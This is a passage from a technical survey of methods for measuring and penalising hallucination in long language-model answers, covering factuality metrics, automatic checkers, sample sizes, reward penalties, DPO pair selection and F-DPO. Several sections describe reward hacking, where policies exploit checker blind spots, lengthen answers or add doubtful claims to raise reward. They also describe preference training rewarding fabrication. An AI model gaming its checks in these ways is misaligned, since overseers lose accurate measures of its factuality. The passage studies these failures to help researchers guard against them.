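True recall would be the share of all relevant facts that the answer includes, but nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts for most questions. SAFE and VeriScore replace the list with a constant, $K$. An answer with at least $K$ supported claims has full recall, and one with fewer has a recall of $s/K$. The combined score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

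$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{s}{n}, \quad R = \min\left(\frac{s}{K},\,1\right)$$

VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims that all the tested models make on a given type of task, which was 26 for biographies. The Marant biography, with four of its five claims supported, scores 0.26. A version with 20 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.71, despite its ten unsupported claims.

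When an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2s/(n+K)$, so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the five-claim Marant biography, that threshold is 13%. Training on this score would therefore reward adding doubtful claims to a short answer. Song and colleagues acknowledge that $F_1@K$ favours longer answers and question whether longer is always better. $K$ is also the same for every biography, so an answer about someone with only ten recorded facts can never reach full recall.

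Wang and colleagues use a checklist for each question instead. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a list of points that a good answer should cover, drawing on a reference document where there is one. A third model merges the lists, with at most 25 points, and marks each point as required or optional. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional points, its coverage is

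$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8 \cdot \dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if a required point is missing} \\[2ex] 0.8 + 0.2 \cdot \dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if all required points are covered} \end{cases}$$

If a checklist has no optional points, an answer that covers all the required ones scores 0.8. Suppose the checklist for Marant has four required points (her dates, her education, her moss catalogue and her book) and two optional ones. An answer that leaves out her dates scores 0.6, however many other facts it includes. Adding the dates raises the score to 0.8, and adding one optional point raises it to 0.9.

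Of these measures, this one is closest to what coverage ought to mean, but it depends on the models that write the lists. The merged list includes every point that either model considered required, which tends to make it long and may penalise a concise answer. The judge also labels support and coverage separately, so an answer that gives Marant's birth year as 1871 might still get credit for covering her dates.

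Wang and colleagues' results seem inconsistent with their statement that their main coverage figure is "gated by grounding", at least if the gate gives zero coverage to any answer with an unsupported sentence. Average coverage could then never exceed the share of fully supported answers, but for the untrained Qwen3-4B, coverage was 0.459 and that share was only 0.214.

### How averaging changes the result

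Two researchers can agree on which claims are false and still report different hallucination rates, depending on whether they give equal weight to each claim or to each answer. Suppose a model writes a 40-claim biography of a famous person, with 10 claims false, and a 10-claim biography of an obscure person, with 9 false. Pooling the claims gives 19 errors out of 50, or 38%. Averaging the two biographies' rates, 25% and 90%, gives 57.5%.

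This may explain a discrepancy in the results of Chen, Asai and colleagues. On Biography, a set of prompts that ask for accounts of particular people's lives, they report the average number of claims per answer for Qwen3-8B, as well as its hallucination rate:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| Correct claims per answer | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Error rate calculated from these counts | 71% | 37% |
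| Hallucination rate reported | 76.2% | 45.8% |

The counts give the pooled rate. The reported rates would be higher than this if the researchers averaged over answers, as FActScore does, and if answers with fewer claims tended to have a larger share of errors. That tendency is plausible if the model writes less about obscure people, since Min and colleagues found lower precision for rarer subjects. But they also found that later claims in an answer are less accurate, which would tend to give longer answers a larger share of errors.

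Chen, Asai and colleagues do not explain the difference, and it could have another cause. For example, a refusal with no claims adds nothing to the counts, but it would raise the averaged rate if the scoring program gave it a precision of zero. The choice of rate affects how large the improvement looks, since the pooled error rate fell by 48% in relative terms and the reported rate by 40%.

Chen, Asai and colleagues report a headline reduction of about 39% in the hallucination rate for long answers. This figure is also an average, here giving equal weight to two benchmarks, Biography and WildHallucinations, the second of which covers a wider range of subjects.

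## How far can automatic checks of factuality be trusted?

Most published hallucination rates for long answers depend on labels from a language model. Errors in these labels distort the rate, and if the labels also supply the training reward, the policy learns from the errors. Researchers therefore compare the model's labels with human labels, although people make mistakes too.

### Agreement with people

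For FActScore, Min and colleagues had people check biographies from three systems against Wikipedia. Two people labelled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues then compared the human scores with scores from two automatic checkers that read retrieved Wikipedia passages. One checker used ChatGPT. The other used a small Llama model and accepted a claim only if a second program, which estimates how well the claim's words fit the Wikipedia text, also accepted it.

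| Biographies written by | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision according to people | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Precision according to the ChatGPT checker | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Precision according to the Llama checker | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT checker's F1 on unsupported claims | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama checker's F1 on unsupported claims | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |

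F1 combines two shares: how many of the flagged claims were really unsupported, and how many of the unsupported claims the checker flagged.

The Llama checker came within two points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, yet the ChatGPT checker was better at judging individual claims. The Llama checker wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others, so its mistakes largely cancelled out, whereas the ChatGPT checker mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims. Mistakes that cancel out do little harm when researchers compare average scores, but more in training, where each answer gets its own reward.

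Song and colleagues object that SAFE's developers evaluated it only on FActScore's biographies. They tested VeriScore on a wider range of text. Three people labelled the same 50 claims and all agreed on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The best automatic checker, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, reached an F1 of 0.84 against the human labels. But the people saw the same search extracts as the checker, so this score measures how well the model checks claims against those extracts and excludes mistakes caused by the search finding nothing useful.

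More recent tests still show substantial disagreement. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged whether 80 claims were fully supported by their cited sources, and they agreed with a language model on 69% of the claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher did not consider fully supported, so the share of claims judged to lack full support was about 22 percentage points higher for the researchers than for the model. Agreement rose to 75% when one system whose claims were hard to interpret was excluded. With only 80 claims, the 69% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

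Language models check facts less accurately when they have no documents to consult. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a mixture of accurate texts and texts with inserted errors, such as a changed date, to check. Replying "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always did so would score 50%. On the English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% and GPT-5.4 scored 71%, while most of the other models scored between 50% and 70%. Web search helped the five Qwen3 models tested with it, but the stronger ones gained little. Inserted errors may differ from natural ones, though the models' accuracy on these texts correlated at 0.95 with their accuracy on English texts containing natural hallucinations.

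### Where the errors come from

Missing evidence is the main cause of checking errors in FActScore. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that the ChatGPT checker had judged wrongly. In 70% of cases the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence, and in another 17% irrelevant passages caused the error. The checker misjudged the claim despite having the right passage in only one of the 30 cases.

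A checker that searches the web can still fail to find support for a claim that may be true. One claim in Song and colleagues' tests was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. VeriScore marked it as unsupported because no search extract mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a newer method, FaStFact, that uses longer pieces of documents because extracts are often insufficient.

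The choice of source also affects the count of unsupported claims more than the count of supported ones. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure. The number of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with the number from the original method, but the number of unsupported claims, which a factuality penalty relies on, correlated at only 0.82.

People also miss evidence. Min and colleagues checked 30 PerplexityAI claims that people had labelled unsupported and found three of the labels wrong. One of the three claims was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia confirmed on the newspaper's page but not on his. Sources can be inconsistent too. *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out that FActScore assumes the source never contradicts itself, yet a Wikipedia page in the original study credited a film with one award in a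 table and several in the text.

Splitting an answer badly into claims is another source of error. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without their context. Missing claims are harder to assess. For *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two people rated the extracted claims and counted how many claims the model had left out. Their ratings correlated at 0.74, but their counts at only 0.58.

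Even a rare splitting error can matter if it hides a hallucination from the checker. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a model may change a claim while extracting it. Suppose a biography says Ilse Marant was born in 1871, but the correct year is 1874. A model that has learned the correct year might write "1874" in the extracted claim, and the checker would miss the biography's error. Splitting can also lose the connection between facts. One answer in Song and colleagues' study said that Chuck Norris's 1968 karate victory "solidified" his reputation. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without confirming that the victory strengthened his reputation.

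The wording of a checker's instructions can also affect its judgement. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o chose between two long factual answers at a time. Its agreement with the correct choices rose from 63% to 78% when the researchers changed only the prompt and how they read its replies. The paper also cites Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that an assertive style can distort how many errors people think an answer contains. Checking claim by claim should reduce this effect compared with judging whole answers, because the checker sees only short statements.

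A checker can also accept a falsehood because it has learned the same falsehood. In Min and colleagues' tests, the small Llama model accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even though one of the retrieved passages described him as a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues attribute the mistake to the model's association of names with nationalities.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied this kind of mistake by training small models on profiles of invented people. They varied how often a surname determined other details, such as a birthplace, and tested detectors that look for signs of uncertainty in a model's output or internal state. The stronger the link, the worse the detectors spotted false answers, because a model shows little uncertainty when a false answer fits a familiar pattern. They also tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B,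 on SimpleQA. When the subjects of the question and the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, most detectors did barely better than chance.

Reading documents gives a checker some protection against such associations, but Oboh's case shows that it is incomplete. Shortcuts may weaken this protection further. FaStFact uses the checking model's confidence to reduce the number of searches, which could let through the errors the model is most confident about.

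### What checker errors do to a measured improvement

Suppose a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If $h$ is the true share of false claims, $s$ the share of them that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

When 40% of claims are false, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 38%. If training reduces the true rate to 20%, the measured rate falls to 24%. The checker has understated the improvement, showing 14 percentage points instead of 20. A researcher who knows both error rates can recover the true figure:

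$$h = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

For a measured rate of 24%, this gives 0.14/0.7 = 20%.

The same checker becomes a less reliable source of reward as the policy improves. When 40% of claims are false, 84% of the claims it flags are actually false. That share drops to 67% when 20% of claims are false, and to 30% when 5% are, so the penalty then falls mainly on correct statements. This may partly explain why both of Min and colleagues' checkers had their lowest F1 on PerplexityAI, which made the fewest unsupported claims.

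The correction assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same, but training can change them. Suppose the policy still makes false claims 40% of the time, but the checker now catches only half of them and still wrongly flags 10% of true claims. The measured rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 26%. It has fallen by 12 points without any real improvement, close to the 14-point fall that came from halving the errors. Applying the correction with the old error rates gives an estimate of 23%, which is even further from the actual 40%.

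The share of false claims that a checker catches can fall during training even if the checker stays the same. For example, a checker might catch 95% of false dates but only 20% of false claims about a person's influence, for which evidence is harder to find. If dates make up 80% of the false claims, it catches 80% overall. Answers with false dates lose reward more often than answers with false claims about influence, so training makes false dates less common, even if the policy has no intention to deceive. Once dates make up only 40% of the false claims, the checker catches 50%.

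### Using different checkers for training and evaluation

A second checker can reveal this shift if its weaknesses differ from the first one's. If it catches 80% of each kind of false claim and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, its measured rate stays at 38%, which shows researchers that nothing has improved. But if it retrieves the same extracts from the same source, it will probably miss many of the same errors.

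Chen, Kulikov and colleagues partly separated the checks used in training from those used in evaluation. During training, a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters extracted and checked claims in their faster version of VeriScore. For evaluation, they used the original VeriScore, with smaller models fine-tuned for each task. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged overall quality in training, and GPT-4o judged it in evaluation. They fairly describe the use of separate VeriScore versions as "partial evidence" that the policy had not simply adapted to one checker. Both versions follow the same design and rely on Google Search, so both could miss a false claim that is hard to check with search extracts.

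Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3 using a Qwen model that checked answers for contradictions, but evaluated its long answers using GPT models that checked whether claims were supported. An answer that avoided contradiction by making claims too obscure to check would do well in training but badly in this evaluation. The two checkers could still accept the same false claims that are common in the text on which both model families trained.

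A metric's name does not show whether two checkers differ. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5, so its scores are not directly comparable with VeriScore results from the fine-tuned models.

Human labels provide a better test. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) used VeriScore to guide a model while it wrote, then asked people to judge sentences from its answers. Agreement between people and VeriScore was no lower than for a system without this guidance. That is encouraging, but only 95 judgements remained after the researchers excluded sentences that people could not classify. The guidance also left the model's weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually shift a model towards errors that the checker misses.

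Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the model's answers, and they acknowledge that training may have favoured answers that suit VeriScore's quirks. Having people score every answer would be expensive, at about $4 each, but an audit large enough to detect a fall from 80% to 50% in the share of false claims caught would cost a few hundred dollars. It would need about 40 false claims from the model before training and 40 from the model after it, each from a different answer.

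### Detectors on unfamiliar text

Some detectors learn to recognise hallucinations from examples instead of searching for evidence. Using them as rewards would take little compute, but they often perform poorly on text unlike their training data.

Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, trained small classifiers on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The better of his two main designs had an average F1 of 0.72 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.44 on the other two. Older designs fell from 0.64 to 0.43, so the new one had an advantage mainly on familiar data. Training on two benchmarks in turn lowered the better design's average on benchmarks outside its final training run from 0.44 to 0.39, though it raised the other main design's average from 0.43 to 0.47.

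These averages should be read with some caution. Preiß excluded nine of the ten runs trained on ReFact, one of the three benchmarks, because those classifiers had an F1 of zero in validation. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are in a benchmark, so differences in that rate may explain part of the drop.

Fine-tuning a whole language model as a detector has given uneven results too. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on texts with inserted errors, and both improved on new examples from the same collection. On outside benchmarks, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on records of AI agents using software tools. The training data included English text and English agent records, so a lack of English examples cannot explain the losses. Qiu and colleagues suggest the outside benchmarks contained different types of error and more complex contexts.

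A fixed detector can also become less reliable during reinforcement learning, because the policy changes and its answers may become less like the examples the detector learned from. Good results on answers collected before reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence that the detector will still work by the end of it.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Even a perfect checker can give a misleading result if the sample is too small. Suppose one model answers 40% of short questions wrongly and another answers 35% wrongly. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test that would report a difference by chance only 5% of the time. The number of independent answers they need from each model is approximately

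$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.35 \times 0.65\,\big]}{(0.40-0.35)^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

With the checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, the measured rates would be 38% and 34.5%. Because this gap is smaller, the number of answers needed per model rises to nearly 3,000.

Asking both models the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed to detect a difference in their error rates. If the second model corrects the first on 10% of questions and introduces a new error on 5%, fewer than 500 questions are enough with a perfect checker. The size of the reduction depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong, which researchers may not know in advance.

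The claims in a long answer are not independent observations, because a model tends to get many things right about a famous person and many things wrong about an obscure one. One error can also lead to others. If a model confuses Marant with another botanist, it may give the wrong birthplace, university and book. The biographies in Min and colleagues' human evaluation contained an average of 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system. At 30 claims each, 49 biographies would supply 1,470 claims but fewer than 1,470 independent observations.

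Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of claims by

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

Here $k$ is the number of claims per answer, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within an answer. $\rho$ is 0 if claims from the same answer are no more alike than claims from different answers, and 1 if every answer is either entirely true or entirely false. With 30 claims per answer and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.2, the multiplier is 6.8, so the researchers would need about 10,000 claims from 333 biographies.

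Smaller samples can still separate models that differ widely. When Min and colleagues repeatedly drew 40, 100 or 200 prompts from a set of 500, the ranking of 12 models and a set of human-written biographies usually stayed the same.

The Biography benchmark used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues has 183 prompts. Under the same assumptions, its claims provide as much information as about 800 independent ones, enough to detect a difference of roughly 7 percentage points. Their online training raised precision on this benchmark from 25.9% to 47.1%, far too large a gain to be sampling error. But their DPO model reached 46.6%, and a gap of half a point is almost no evidence of which method produces more accurate biographies.

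## How is a penalty built into preference data and reward models?

The simplest penalty subtracts a multiple of the share of false claims from the preference score. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer and $h(y)$ is the share of its claims that are false, the policy trains on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, h(y)$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much false claims count relative to judges' preferences. Suppose an invented detail raises the preference score by 0.3 and makes one in ten of the response's claims false. The penalty is $0.1\lambda$, so the detail lowers the total reward only if $\lambda$ is above 3. If $\lambda$ is 2, the detail still raises the total reward by 0.1.

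### Why no single weight suits every answer

A value of $\lambda$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the preference score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 0.3 points higher than another wins about 57% of comparisons. In the earlier example of the two Marant biographies, the one with the false year scored 0.94 points higher than the vaguer, true one. If one of its five claims is false, $\lambda$ must exceed 4.7 for the true biography to score higher.

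The right weight also depends on the answer's length. One false claim among fifty adds only 0.02 to $h$, so $\lambda$ must exceed 15 to outweigh a gain of 0.3 points from including that claim. Developers could instead subtract a fixed amount for each false claim, but a long answer would then lose more points than a short one with the same precision.

Checker errors raise the required weight further. The checker in the earlier example, which catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, will flag an average of one claim in an answer with ten true claims, and 1.7 if one of the ten is false. The invented detail therefore adds 0.07 to the measured share instead of 0.1, and $\lambda$ must exceed 4.3. But a higher $\lambda$ also increases the penalty for every true claim that the checker wrongly flags, which pushes the policy towards leaving such claims out.

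### Teaching the reward model to recognise errors

A reward model can learn the penalty from its training comparisons, so nobody has to choose $\lambda$. The size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward then depends on how often false answers lose in those comparisons.

OpenAI trained GPT-4's reward models partly on labelled comparisons based on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For tasks with a source text, GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in an answer and rewrote the answer without them. OpenAI then paired the rewrite with the original, with the rewrite as the preferred answer. This second method produces training data cheaply, but any error that GPT-4 misses stays in the preferred answer.

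The reward model also needs enough information to apply what it has learned. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, studied this problem in LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons and told annotators to prefer the answer with fewer hallucinations. The resulting reward model still sometimes missed hallucinations because it started from the same weak image understanding as the policy.

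Fact-RLHF gives the reward model extra text about each image, such as five existing captions, both when it is trained on the comparisons and when it scores new answers. If the policy describes a dog that none of the captions mention, the reward model has some evidence that the description is wrong. The method also subtracts reward for long answers and for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

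Sun and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter policy on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 image questions on which GPT-4 rates answers for hallucination. The average rating was 1.8 both before reinforcement learning and after training with the ordinary reward model. The same training raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, from 86.3 to 93.4. Sun and colleagues attribute the mismatch to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward in a way the designers did not want, here by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Fact-RLHF raised the MMHal-Bench rating to 2.1 and the LLaVA-Bench score to 94.1.

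The comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the other penalties. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench. Captions can also miss details. In one of the paper's examples of a more helpful answer, the trained model names a particular airport in Houston, while the reference answer is only that the photograph shows an airport in Houston.

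### Reward models that distrust unfamiliar content

A reward model that works from text alone has to score many claims that fall outside its knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that the reward model's scores for such claims depend on the unfamiliar examples in its training data. It gives high scores to unfamiliar content in general if those examples mostly had high scores, and low scores if they mostly had low ones.

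Kang and colleagues argue that a reward model does more harm by overrating answers than by underrating them. Overrating an invented detail trains the policy to write more like it, while underrating a true detail mainly makes the policy say less. They therefore trained a "conservative" reward model on answers written by Llama 2 7B, which was also the base model for the reward model and the policy. Llama 2 usually makes mistakes on subjects it does not know, so most answers about unfamiliar subjects in this data have low scores.

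For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts. Those answers can include facts that Llama 2 has not learned, so the reward model may learn to score obscure details highly. They labelled the training answers for both reward models using FActScore, with 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one. Under this scoring, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true.

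| Share of facts that are true | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47% | 45% |
| With the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| With the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Training with either reward model led to about the same number of true facts per answer, so the improvement came from removing false ones. The policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote less on unfamiliar subjects. Before this training, the model described a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy when asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet series. Afterwards, it said only that the work was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is closer, although *Sam and Friends* was a television programme.

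FActScore was used both to label the training data and to measure the result, so the policy may have learned some of the metric's quirks. Caution about unfamiliar content may also not explain the whole gain, because the conservative reward model was trained on answers much like those it later scored, which would help any reward model.

### Ranking a model's own answers

DPO can penalise hallucination only through the choice of preference pairs. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each prompt, scored each for truthfulness, and paired every two answers with different scores, so ten answers to one prompt can yield 45 pairs.

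"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" compared two ways of scoring claims. The first used FActScore's procedure, with Wikipedia as the reference. The second needed no reference. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a small Llama model answered it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer was the claim's score. For the claim about Marant's birth year in her biography, the question would be when she was born. If the model gave 1871 in 6 of the 20 answers and no other year more often, the claim would score 0.3. The second method is easier to apply to subjects without a reliable reference, but a claim would score high if the model consistently gave the same wrong year.

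Before DPO, Llama 2 7B gave an average of 12.2 correct facts and 5.2 false ones per answer when writing biographies of well-known people. DPO on pairs ranked by FActScore changed this to 17.1 correct and 2.0 false. DPO on pairs ranked by the model's confidence reduced false facts by about as much, to 2.1, but correct facts also fell slightly, to 11.3.

FActScore was again both the training signal and the main measure, but Tian and colleagues also paid people to check answers from the older Llama 1 model. Accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85% according to the human checkers, and from 67% to 92% according to FActScore. FActScore's figures were higher, but the improvement was nearly the same size. Training also made the answers less conversational in 31 of 40 cases, as judged by GPT-4.

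Taking the chosen answers from a more accurate source can make the trained model less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B access to retrieved documents while it wrote biographies, which raised precision from 39% to 55%. They then ran DPO with these biographies as the chosen answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers, and the model's precision without documents fell to 23.5%. When they instead built the pairs by ranking the model's unaided answers by FActScore, precision rose slightly, from 37.9% to 41.6%.

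The likely reason is that the better biographies contained facts the model did not know. DPO could teach it to write similarly detailed claims, but not to tell which details were true. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' result for reward models, and it means that factually accurate preference data is not enough to make the trained model accurate.

### Combining factuality with other preferences

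Lin and colleagues then trained the much larger Llama 2 70B on general instructions. They used the model itself to identify prompts that called for facts, so that a request for a story about a pig on the moon, for example, would not produce a factuality pair. The model generated four answers to each factual prompt, and a checker used retrieved documents to measure the share of correct facts in each answer. The answers with the highest and lowest shares formed a pair. The researchers added these pairs to an ordinary set based on the model's ratings of how well its own answers followed the instructions.

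| Pairs used for DPO | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Precision | Change in length | Win rate on general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | – | 27.1% |
| Instruction following | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | +22% | 50% (baseline) |
| Factuality | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | −5% | 40.8% |
| Both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | +14% | 51.7% |

The last column gives the share of comparisons won against the model trained on instruction-following pairs alone. The model trained on both sets of pairs produced almost five fewer false facts per biography than that baseline, and only one fewer correct fact. But its precision was no better than before DPO. Most of the method's reported gain of 5.6 percentage points over standard training came from an earlier stage, in which Lin and colleagues replaced human-written example answers to factual prompts with the model's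 own.

They also tried using the additive formula to choose pairs. They added five times the share of correct facts to an instruction-following score between 1 and 5, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to 5. One false claim in ten therefore lowered the total by half a point. The resulting model had a precision of 45.1% and a win rate of 50.1%, barely different from the model trained on two separate sets of pairs. However, this result covers a single value of $\lambda$, and the formula affected only the choice of pairs, so it is only weak evidence of how an additive penalty would work during reinforcement learning.

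All these methods label whole answers, so DPO can still raise the probability of a false claim in the chosen answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses a model to label each sentence as true or false. Training then ignores false sentences in the chosen answer and true sentences in the rejected one. In the earlier fifty-claim biography of Marant, training would not directly raise the probability of the sentence containing the false year. Because the method depends on accurate sentence labels, *Mask-DPO* also evaluates with FActScore to check for reward hacking.

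### Why the more factual answer is often shorter

A model is often accurate on a few central facts about a subject and less reliable as it adds detail. Suppose 90% of its first five claims are correct, and 50% of the next ten. Its expected precision is 90% if it stops after five claims but falls to 63% if it continues to fifteen. Ranking by precision would therefore usually favour the short answer, even though the long one contains about five more correct facts.

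Chance strengthens the effect, because a short answer is more likely to be free of errors even if the model is equally reliable throughout. Developers who sample ten answers and choose the one with the highest precision are therefore likely to pick a short one.

DPO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. If the chosen answers are usually shorter, the policy can reduce its loss by stopping early, without becoming more accurate about any particular fact. Length matching, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used for their pairs, prevents this. If half the long answers and half the short ones are chosen, length no longer predicts which answer is chosen, and the remaining differences have more to do with content.

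Lin and colleagues used a less direct safeguard, discarding any factuality pair whose answers differed by more than half a point in instruction following. Their instruction-following score favoured detailed answers, so this should have excluded many pairs of very different length. Even so, the model trained only on factuality pairs wrote slightly shorter biographies.

Answers matched on word count can still differ in how many claims they make. An answer with three checkable claims and general remarks about Marant's love of nature might win against an equally long answer with ten checkable claims. Matching the number of claims as well would prevent this, but it would leave fewer usable pairs.

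A factuality penalty does not always shorten answers. Tian and colleagues trained Llama models on FActScore pairs without length matching. The number of facts per biography rose from 17.4 to 19.1 for Llama 2. It fell from 25.9 to 18.6 for Llama 1, mostly because the biographies contained fewer false facts.

### F-DPO: correcting preferences that favour a false answer

Developers who already have a large preference dataset may want to correct it instead of collecting new pairs. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose F-DPO for this purpose. Each answer receives a label $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. For each pair, the method calculates

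$$\Delta h = h_{\text{rejected}} - h_{\text{chosen}}$$

If judges chose the Marant biography with the false year over the vaguer, true one, $\Delta h$ is −1. F-DPO then swaps the two answers, so the true biography becomes the chosen one and $\Delta h$ becomes 1. Whenever the factuality labels differ, F-DPO makes the factual answer the chosen one, however small the error in the other answer and however much judges preferred it.

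The second change concerns the DPO loss. Let $m$ be the amount by which training has increased the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and F-DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

When both answers have the same label, $\Delta h$ is 0 and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. When only the rejected answer is hallucinated, the loss falls to ordinary DPO's starting level only once the policy's lead reaches $\lambda$. The main experiments used $\lambda = 100$. The paper gives no value for $\beta$, so the example below assumes 0.1, a common choice. The "push" is how strongly a pair changes $m$, as a percentage of the maximum.

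| Lead of the factual answer, $m$ | DPO loss | DPO push | F-DPO loss | F-DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 10.00 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 12% | 8.00 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1% | 5.01 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.69 | 50% |

F-DPO's loss at the start is more than fourteen times as large as ordinary DPO's, but its push is only twice as large. More importantly, the push in F-DPO hardly weakens as the lead grows. Ordinary DPO largely stops pushing on a pair once the chosen answer has a comfortable lead, which helps keep the policy close to its starting point. F-DPO removes most of this restraint for pairs that differ in factuality. The table also shows that the push is already near its maximum, which may explain why Chaduvula and colleagues saw diminishing returns at very high $\lambda$.

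### How well F-DPO works

Chaduvula and colleagues started with about 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset, and had GPT-4o-mini label the answers. They added false answers by asking a language model to insert two or three subtle errors into correct ones. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 had a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one, 15,000 had two factual answers, and 10,000 had two hallucinated answers. They trained seven open models and had GPT-4o-mini rate answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers rated below 5.

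| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, which supports the argument that training on preferences alone can reward fabrication. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in every model. But Gemma-2-2B still had a slightly higher rate after F-DPO than before training, although the paper claims consistent improvement over the untrained models.

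For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone reduced the rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, the margin alone to 15.0%, and the two together to 8.4%. The margin may have such a large effect alone because it also affects pairs in the wrong order. Without swapping, such a pair has a $\Delta h$ of −1, so the formula adds 100 to its lead. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the pair's gradient is almost zero at the start, so training effectively ignores it.

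The labels are a weak point because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to mark vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated, as well as false ones. The careful biography that says "the 1870s" might therefore also be labelled 1. Then $\Delta h$ would be 0, and training would keep the judges' preference for the false year.

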